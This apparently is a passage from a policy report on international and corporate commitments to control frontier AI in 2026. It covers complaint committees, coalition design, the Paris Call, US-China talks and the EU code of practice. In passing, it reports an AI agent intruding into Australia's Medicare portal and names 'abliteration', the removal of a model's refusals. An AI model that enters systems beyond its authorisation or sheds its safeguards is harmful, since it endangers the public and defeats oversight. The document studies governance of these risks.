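Employees are the most likely exception, because they may know that a test was cut short. The Aarhus rules exclude anonymous complaints, but the committee can keep a complainant's name confidential. An AI committee would need at least the same power, and a rule against retaliation like the one Belarus broke. It should also accept complaints from outside researchers and from governments whose systems an AI agent has entered. The Australian government would have had strong evidence after the intrusion into its Medicare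 portal. But only two of the entries in the Aarhus collection come from governments, so a committee that relied on governments to complain would probably be idle.

The committee could avoid much of the secrecy by judging governments instead of models. Aarhus findings concern what a state's laws and authorities do. An AI committee could similarly ask whether a government had required pre-release tests, whether its regulator had seen the results, and how many days it took to warn another country. A regulator can answer these questions without handing over the model. If it can't say whether a developer ran a required test, the committee could record that as a finding.

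This wouldn't settle a case in which the regulator and the complainant disagree about what a test showed. A few experts with security clearance could examine the records on the company's premises, and the committee could publish its conclusion while keeping the details secret. Outsiders would have to take more on trust than they do with Aarhus findings. The experts would also need to be independent of the industry, but many people who understand frontier models work for the companies or recently did. The Aarhus parties argued over one official from the Commission's legal service, and an AI committee would face the same argument over nearly every candidate.

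Where the developers are based matters even more. A committee in Southeast Asia or Africa could examine how governments there buy and use AI, but it couldn't make an American or Chinese company open its records. Singapore's haze law suggests that a group of countries could partly solve this by requiring any company that sells to their hospitals or ministries to answer the committee's questions. A company that refused would lose those customers, but they might not be important to it.

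The Aarhus timetable would suit frontier AI even less than a court's. An AI committee would need a fast track like the special rapporteur's for urgent cases, short deadlines for replies, and the power to draw conclusions from a refusal to answer. It would also need compulsory financial contributions, because the Aarhus parties have shown that governments can easily slow a committee that depends on voluntary ones. Governments could base each country's contribution on the computing power located there, so that the states with the most to explain paid the most, but those states would also have the most reason to refuse.

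## Bringing in more states, including the United States and China

American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading AI models, so a commitment that leaves out both countries can do little about the most capable systems. But a text that both would sign today might require very little of either. Barrett's coalitions face the same trade-off between having many members and requiring a lot of them. Other researchers think states can reduce this trade-off by choosing which countries join first, or by letting members accept different duties.

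### Who joins first

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that the order in which states join an agreement affects how deep it becomes. They favoured starting with the states that most want to cooperate and admitting others once they are ready to accept the rules. Reluctant states then have no say in writing the rules.

In an invented example, five countries are negotiating how many days independent experts must spend testing a frontier model before its release. Provided the others take part, country A would accept up to 60 days, B 50, C 40, D 20 and E 10. If all five have to agree on one rule, they can require only 10 days, because E won't accept more. If A, B and C start alone, they can agree on 40.

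Suppose the three founders share reports of AI incidents only with members, and D and E want these reports enough to accept double their original limits. D now joins at 40 days. E would accept at most 20, so it stays out. If E had been a founder, it would have received the reports from the start and would have had no reason to accept more than 10.

The European Union grew roughly this way. Six countries founded the European Economic Community in 1957, and later applicants had to accept the rules already in place. Britain stayed out at first, then joined in 1973, accepting a farm policy it disliked to gain access to the market. A coalition on AI safety would have to offer outsiders something they want nearly as much.

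The political scientist Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off depends on every member having the same duty. If members can accept different duties, a reluctant newcomer doesn't weaken anyone else's. In the example, A could promise 60 days of testing, B 50 and so on, and E could join by promising 10. The table shows the total days of testing required in a year, first if each country's companies release one frontier model, then if E's companies release 16 and the other countries' companies still release one per country.

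| Arrangement | Members | Days per model | Total, one model each | Total, 16 models from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, all five as founders | A to E | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| One rule, A, B and C as founders | A to D | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Separate duties | A to E | 10 to 60 | 180 | 330 |

If each country has one model, starting with a strict agreement among the committed countries produces more than three times as much testing as a single weak rule for all five. But if most of the developers are in country E, the strict agreement produces less testing than the weak one, because it does not require tests for 16 of the 20 models. Starting small therefore works best when the founders can do without the most reluctant country or can eventually attract it. In AI, the most reluctant country may be the one with the leading companies.

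Separate duties do best in both columns of the table, but the table assumes that A will keep testing for 60 days while E's companies release their models after 10 and win A's customers, and A probably won't. Differences matter less for some duties than for others. A country loses little by reporting incidents faster than its neighbours do, but a limit on the size of training runs achieves little if the largest developer has a looser one. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and the 1994 sulphur protocol set a separate ceiling for each country. Both show that governments can make unequal duties work when they can measure what everyone is doing.

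### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing and independent evaluation. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

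The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies because a company can adopt a test for itself, but only a government can require the company's competitors to adopt it. The signatories didn't promise to impose that requirement, and they left the thresholds for later negotiations.

The published list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two because its president and prime minister both signed. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other countries are Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another country may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted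 twice.

President Macron's name isn't on the Finnish list. France instead launched the Paris Call in November, and the other five governments that signed it had all signed the September text. Macron's absence from the list can be confusing because *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes an emerging alliance that includes the leaders of Canada, France and Norway, and Macron was discussing AI rules with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, around the time Støre was collecting signatures. Besides the United States, China and Britain, the September list also lacks Japan and India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

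The signatories have so far used neither way around the trade-off. They look like the committed founders Downs and colleagues had in mind, but they accepted no strict duties that newcomers would have to match, and they did not offer the United States or China lighter ones. They could still adopt strict duties by requiring independent tests for any frontier model sold in their countries. With the EU taking part, few developers would want to give up so large a market. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closer to Gilligan's approach at the meeting that produced the Paris Call, where Libnanews reports she stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

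Domestic critics would prefer governments to start with existing laws. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking, make developers liable, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This would be faster and could still allow for a treaty. But it gives countries without large markets or leading developers no way to protect themselves, and it depends partly on the American government acting.

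### From an incident channel to Shenzhen

The United States and China were holding separate talks. Their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, the day before the Call. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to high-risk incidents. Trump played down the subject, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," as quoted in The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

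If an AI agent from the United States or China broke into a power company in the other country, the victim might suspect its rival's army. A communication channel between the two governments can prevent dangerous misunderstandings like this, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined.

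Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result more broadly than the promise about launching major military operations, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent's version would apply to an air-defence system that chooses which incoming missile to shoot down. Under the narrower promise, a general could approve an offensive and leave AI to select thousands of targets.

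In the Chinese account, published by Xinhua and relayed by Rediff, Xi spoke of human control without singling out military decisions, so the specific military promise rests on the American account.

Even the narrower version goes further than the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that commitment to major operations in general would cover more activities, but may not make it much deeper, because American policy already requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Both armed forces could probably continue most of what they were doing. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

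Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November, according to Frudd. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the regulations destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". This was a clear change of tone from September. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says the understanding includes other safeguards but doesn't name any.

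Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own supply. If they keep buying less, the threat to cut off sales will do much less to deter China from breaking an agreement.

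### Trump's objections and Xi's offer

Trump told the UN in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue there or elsewhere "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same meeting, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer coordination of governance and technical standards and for a global framework "at an early date". He also attacked Pax Silica, an American initiative to make chip and AI supply chains less dependent on China, as an attempt to force countries to choose sides.

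The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), an opinion article, gives reasons to doubt that China is ready for strict global rules and that the United States is the only obstacle. China appears to be catching up in advanced models and is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would limit it just as its advantages grew. Xi spoke in Washington of shared responsibility and human control, but he did not agree to slow down. When Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace combined with tighter export controls, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering.

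The two governments may therefore differ more over where to make rules than over how strict the rules should be. China gives up little by supporting a UN framework that requires consensus, since no limit could be imposed on China without its agreement. It also helped found a separate intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began in July. This is the kind of rival grouping that Villalobos and Maas feared. We could learn more from Beijing's offer if it included a substantial concession, such as letting foreign experts test a Chinese model before release.

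An agreement could also begin with the most powerful states instead of the most willing ones. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries then signed the treaty, which has no court and no inspectors. It left out underground tests, partly because the negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. France and China refused to join, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

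The founders of that treaty could detect most forbidden tests from outside the other country's borders, which isn't possible with AI training or internal use. A similar start for AI would have to concern something visible, such as whether a government warned another of an incident that had reached its networks. The United States and China would also need to invite other countries to join, and so far they have kept their talks bilateral.

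### A UN institution

Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the proposal the same day, and Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes his appeal to developers and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps an institution to set common technical standards.

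The main weakness of this route is American opposition. The General Assembly can create a body by majority vote, so the United States couldn't veto it there as it could in the Security Council. But the Assembly can't make an American company hand over a model for testing, and a new agency would also lack American funding.

Balakrishnan answers that shared interests are best protected by collective action through an inclusive process, and that the UN is the only top-level institution to which every country belongs. Defenders can also point out that the IAEA started with limited powers. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but most non-nuclear states accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970. That history supports starting early. However, the IAEA had American support, and the United States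 had nuclear technology to offer countries that accepted the agency's safeguards. An AI agency without that support would have less to offer, though it could still help poorer countries judge the models that foreign companies sell them.

### Carney's technology stability body

Zeff and colleagues report that Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of major economies, set up the Board in London in April 2009, after bank failures in a few countries damaged the world economy.

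The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the EU and 24 countries and territories, including the United States and China. Its charter creates no legal rights or duties, its members decide by consensus, and it has only a small staff in Basel. Its influence comes from a cycle in which members look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on a standard, often with specialist bodies such as the Basel Committee on bank supervision. G20 leaders endorse the standard, and each member puts it into national law. The members then review one another, and the Board publishes what they have and haven't done.

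The Financial Stability Board's work on large banks shows how countries can agree on a demanding rule without a treaty or a court. Since 2011 the Board has published a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. In 2015 it agreed that these banks must have enough capital and special debt to absorb losses if they fail, equal to at least 16 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets from 2019 and 18 per cent from 2022. Banks based in emerging economies, which in practice meant China's, had until 2025 and 2028 to reach these levels. Chinese banks sold new bonds in 2024 to meet the first deadline. China joined a deep commitment on easier terms, much as Gilligan would recommend.

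A similar body for AI could publish a list of developers whose models exceed an agreed capability threshold and apply stricter duties to those developers. It could let a country with a new testing institute start later. Governments could set up the body without waiting for parliamentary ratification.

The Board's model is harder to apply to AI because it depends on domestic enforcement. Bank supervisors could enforce what the Board agreed because they already had the power to examine a bank's accounts and restrict its business. Most governments have no comparable authority over an AI developer. Banks also need permission to operate in foreign financial centres, which gives host countries leverage. Even with these advantages, governments don't always apply the Board's standards in a crisis. When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, Switzerland arranged its sale to UBS instead of using the resolution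 plan developed over years under these standards.

Defenders can reply that the standards helped create some of the supervisory powers, because each government had to show the others that it could apply them. An AI body could likewise have its members first review whether each has a domestic regulator with access to models. A body without legal powers is also harder to attack as a scheme of global control, although Kratsios objected even to dialogue that moves in that direction. The financial crisis helped the Board persuade reluctant members. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed many governments but haven't yet caused losses on that scale.

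### Partnerships between two countries

Two governments can act faster than twenty. Britain and Canada agreed in May 2024 to share expertise on testing advanced models and to exchange specialists. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to a broader list of possible joint work in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway would share methods for testing models and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two countries would also work together on computing infrastructure and military AI, and look for ways to make their AI rules compatible.

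The ministers committed only to "explore" these areas, and neither country gained a right to inspect anything. The 20 countries behind the September call would also need 190 such partnerships to link every pair. Different pairs might choose different tests, which would recreate the problem the AI institutes' joint exercises were meant to solve.

Supporters would answer that two governments that trust each other can share secret information more easily. British testers have examined American models before release, so a partner of Britain can learn from their methods without its own access to the laboratories. The Norwegian partnership also connects a leader of the September call with a country that didn't sign it. The statement also mentions looking for ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to support each other in larger forums. But a series of partnerships will leave out countries that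 nobody trusts with sensitive results, almost certainly including China.

### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc. Libnanews reports that he plans to draw on the AI Security Institute and to combine international standards with efforts to use AI on major global problems. That combination may help attract countries that care more about access to AI than restraint, but the Paris summit showed how easily safety can lose attention when the agenda is broad.

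The G20's advantage is that the United States and China both belong, as do France, India and Japan. Only six of its 21 members were represented in the September call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and the EU. Burnham's government didn't sign, which could make it easier for Washington to see the British plan as separate from the call. But the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, and the G20 works by consensus. In 2019 its members, including the United States and China, endorsed AI principles that required almost nothing specific.

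A rule on warning other countries about AI incidents would be a realistic aim for the British presidency. The United States and China have already accepted the idea between themselves, and it needn't slow either country's AI development. Countries with frontier developers could promise to notify an affected government within a fixed number of days of discovering an incident, while other countries would only have to name an office that can be reached at any hour. Australia, a G20 member, would have an obvious reason to propose the rule because it waited at least ten days for notice after the Medicare intrusion was discovered.

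## Commitments made by AI developers

AI companies can make safety commitments without waiting for the G20 or any other group of governments. A developer can promise to test its models, report incidents or stop a dangerous project as soon as its board agrees, but the board can withdraw the promise just as quickly.

### How a company's promise differs from a state's

A company can withdraw a safety policy published on its website without notice unless the policy sets a notice period, whereas a government must give a year's notice to leave the Montreal Protocol. Companies also change faster than states. Inflection AI was one of the first seven developers to make safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight months later, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and what remained of the company turned to other work.

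A company that commits on its own to three months of testing gives its rivals a head start, whereas a government that requires the testing delays all the developers under its authority equally. The company can't easily solve this by agreeing with its rivals to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

Unlike a state, a company is subject to a government that can turn its promise into law. A company may therefore make a promise in the hope of showing that no law is needed, or because it expects a law and wants its own practices to become the standard.

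### The White House and Seoul commitments

The Biden administration negotiated the 2023 White House commitments, in which AI companies made eight promises. The companies would have both their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also agreed to share information about risks, reward people who found flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on major social problems.

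Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined the White House accord in September 2023, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple became the sixteenth company in 2024. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the best ones already released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have to act on them. The text set no deadlines and named nobody to check compliance. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

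The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, added a deadline and a condition for stopping. Each of the 16 original signatories agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. A company that couldn't keep a risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more companies joined later.

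The Seoul text is stricter than the White House one because a bad test result has a consequence, but it is easier to satisfy than it looks because each company chooses its own thresholds. The companies had agreed to work with governments on defining them before the Paris summit of February 2025. The summit's programme left out any follow-up on the frameworks that companies had promised to publish by then, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The summit therefore had no session at which anyone had to explain a missing framework.

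### Two texts from autumn 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord covers internal controls and audits, which the 2023 commitments barely addressed. An auditor who examines how a company makes safety decisions may find problems that testing one model would not reveal.

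Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the pact describes four layers of controls and audits, but its signatories say only that they "believe each company should implement" them. The article's author worked at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security conditions with companies, and says a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove such a statement false. The companies use the word "will" only near the end, where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A company could therefore skip every audit without clearly breaking its word, as long as it kept attending the meetings.

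The Paris Call of 9 November is longer and more specific. Its full text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework would focus on cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and to have ways of shutting them down "including during training and internal use", stages that the Council of Europe's convention may exclude. Unlike the earlier texts, the Call also names the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

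The verbs vary in strength here too. Developers *commit* to shutdown mechanisms, but only for operations within their control, which leaves out copies of an open model on other people's computers. They only *acknowledge* the risk of abliteration. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a developer that now gives few outsiders access could argue that it may continue to do so. Governments *commit* to confidential channels for whistleblowers but only *recognize* the need to clarify who pays for large-scale damage.

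| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 | 9 or 10, depending on the list |
| Risks | Biological and cyber misuse, bias, privacy, deceptive content | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Less detailed than in 2023 | Cyber, weapons, loss of control, removal of safeguards |
| Main addition | Outside testing, security of weights, public reports | Thresholds and a promise to stop | Audits of internal controls | Shutdown during training and internal use; public repository of results |
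| Follow-up | None scheduled | Frameworks due by February 2025 | Regular meetings of the companies | No timetable |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four texts. Google and Meta signed the first three but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did not sign the Accord. The Seoul commitments are the only text that any Chinese developer signed. The newer texts impose more duties, but some of the most important companies that signed earlier ones did not sign them.

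### Conflicting lists for the Paris Call

All the lists of governments endorsing the Paris Call include Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) list only these six. Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and Global News also lists Japan.

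The Dutch list may include countries that attended the meeting but did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the French presidency's list of the leaders who took part, and their countries, together with France, are exactly the nine on the Dutch list. But the Call remained open and, according to the Canadian page, its list was being updated, so the other three could also have signed overnight. Six is the safer count until Japan, the United Kingdom or Sierra Leone confirms that it signed. ABC Color also reports that executives from seven companies attended, which probably explains why Libnanews counted seven companies when the Canadian list has ten.

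Versions of the text differ by one word. Those published by Government.nl and by the host, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas where results are urgent. The Canadian version omits the word, which may be a leftover from a draft, but a government that wanted to avoid inspections could cite that wording.

### Scoring companies against their promises

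Jennifer Wang and her co-authors examined the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into specific indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average score was a little over 50 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. A company that scored zero may still have good security but not disclose it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The method also can't detect when a company describes a practice it doesn't follow. Some of the 16 may not have built a model powerful enough for certain promises to apply. The low scores are best read as showing how little an outsider can confirm about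 whether the companies kept their commitments.

Companies' own accounts of their commitments can be inaccurate. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI presented its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous AI abilities, as a way to meet its Bletchley and Seoul commitments. It called itself a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, but only governments had agreed to that text.

The Seoul commitments are easier to track because a framework either exists or doesn't. METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with such policies in December 2025, all of them among the 20 signatories. One signatory, xAI, finished late. It published a draft on the day of the deadline in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. The company had raised billions of dollars and had set the second deadline itself, so the managerial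 school does little to explain the delay. The enforcement school would note that xAI faced almost no consequences for missing the date, but xAI did eventually publish without the threat of a penalty.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and even a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would score only 52 per cent. Few companies said what level of AI ability would lead them to pause development, though that was the most demanding part of the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management and endorsed the Paris Call. Their standard is deliberately high, and they graded the companies' documents rather than their conduct.

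The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a broader index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five, including all three Chinese companies, received grades in the D range. No company received higher than a D for its plans to keep control of systems that surpass human abilities.

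OpenAI or Anthropic comes first in each of the two rankings of companies. Both companies also publish a lot, which raises a company's score under all these methods. A better test would compare a company's statements with records that it didn't write for the public, but nobody outside the companies has had regular access to such records.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

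Suppose that, under the new condition, developer A is two months ahead of developer B and finds that its next model needs six more months of work on safeguards. If A stops alone for six months, B ends up four months ahead. A can pause for at most two months without falling behind. B has no lead, so the condition never requires it to pause. If every developer adopted this condition, pauses would be shortest when the race was closest, which is also when developers have the strongest reasons to skimp on safeguards.

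A promise by each developer to pause for as long as the other does would work better in theory. If both stopped for six months, A would still be two months ahead. But each would have to verify that the other had stopped, and any third developer would have to be far behind or join the pause. Without these conditions, the promise would be little better than the one Anthropic withdrew.

The revision is consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument, since the company gave up a deep promise that had become burdensome and that competitors hadn't matched. It's only one case, though, and Anthropic's managers may also have changed their minds about which measures reduce risk. The company did announce the change, so its rivals know what to expect, as do the rivals of open refusers in Han and colleagues' model.

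The revision also exposed a gap in the Seoul text. Anthropic was still a signatory, and so had promised not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. A policy of continuing development because a competitor is close is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the company sets its own thresholds, and nobody has the authority to decide whether the policy and the promise are compatible.

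### OpenAI matches a promise on evaluators

Reciprocity worked better seven months later. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three proposals: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to any of the proposals.

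The difference from February is probably how much a company has to give up. A pause gives a rival time, whereas hosting an evaluator inside the company takes some staff time and sacrifices some secrecy, about equally for both companies. OpenAI could match the promise without falling behind. Amodei's second proposal, on pace, would require giving up far more and had no comparable pledge behind it.

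Promises that demand little can still matter if they make more demanding ones easier to keep. In the repeated game described earlier, when the reward for cheating is high, a player does better by complying only if the others have at least a one-in-three chance of catching a breach each quarter. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory and can read its training logs might well catch breaches that often. But the rival has to find out too, and its chance of doing so may hardly change if the evaluator reports only to the company's own board or needs the company's permission to publish. We will therefore learn more from the contract between the company and the evaluator than we did from the September announcements.

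The Paris Call came two months after this exchange, and both companies signed it. Its clause on evaluators commits them to less than they had already promised, probably because eight other companies had to accept it. Two developers ready to go further can use the joint text as a minimum and hold each other to the higher standard.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

Coordinated slowing has already prompted an antitrust lawsuit. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among leading developers to delay their next models would give customers fewer choices for longer. Acting for the sake of safety may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition, in a case against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price because, it argued, low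 bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

Antitrust authorities have also acted against companies for agreeing to slow a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be holding back a hazard rather than a safety feature. That difference matters morally, but a court might not give it much weight, since a delayed model might also have brought customers large benefits.

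A president's signature is not a defence to an antitrust charge. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for a scheme to support gasoline prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it, but only Congress could grant an exemption. The companies in the White House Accord can probably use their regular meetings to discuss how to audit their controls, but Trump's involvement wouldn't protect them if they also used those meetings to agree on release dates.

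The legality of a pause depends largely on whether the developers agreed to it. Developers that pause independently don't break the law merely by acting alike. A plaintiff would need evidence of coordination and might quote an exchange like the one between Amodei and Altman, though a promise to admit evaluators doesn't restrict what either company sells.

AI developers can coordinate with less antitrust risk in three ways. They may set technical standards together if the process is open and doesn't favour particular firms. They can join voluntary agreements sponsored by the American government under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if officials follow a formal procedure. Or a regulator can order a delay, which requires no agreement between the companies. All three give a public authority or outside participants a larger role, so antitrust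 law makes the industry's most ambitious promises more dependent on governments.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in attaching voluntary promises to legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act leaves the details of a good assessment to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and civil society. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

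Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, while developers that refuse to sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain bound by the Act in the EU, whereas a company that stays out of the Paris Call has no obligations under it.

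The code adopts the central idea of the Seoul commitments and makes it stricter. A signatory must write a safety framework, define in advance which risks it will not accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model when it brings the model to market. It must examine at least four risks, including loss of control and help with cyber attacks. It must also send the AI Office each updated version of its framework and record the reasons for the changes. A company can still weaken its policy, as Anthropic did, but it would have to justify the change to officials, who can question it.

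Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that means up to €600 million. The EU's courts can review the fines, which gives them an indirect role in enforcing what began as a voluntary code, but they can't rule on the Seoul commitments. The Act applies to models on the European market, so a developer that uses a model only inside its American offices may not be covered.

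A code like this needs a large market and a regulator with money and specialists. A small country could copy the text in a week but would struggle to make a foreign developer answer its questions.

### Promises without teeth

Both texts of autumn 2026 soon drew criticism. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked effective means of enforcement. The Call also sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that regulators and people to do the follow-up were missing, and without them "it will never work".

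Homeland Security Newswire judges the Accord by a more precise test, the legal requirement that security agreements with foreign investors be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Accord by itself meets none of these conditions, and it does not change the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead. The Paris Call would do somewhat better, because its public repository would give outsiders something to compare.

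The American government has made monitoring harder still by keeping some terms secret, so outsiders cannot hold companies to them. In August 2026 the government, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others reviewed a draft plan for examining frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish it and that taking part would be voluntary.

Supporters of the new texts see them as preparation for law, and the Accord says that its steps may be codified. This has some precedent. Three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government. The Seoul frameworks influenced the EU's code. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In each case,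 lawmakers could point to companies that were already doing roughly what the law would require.

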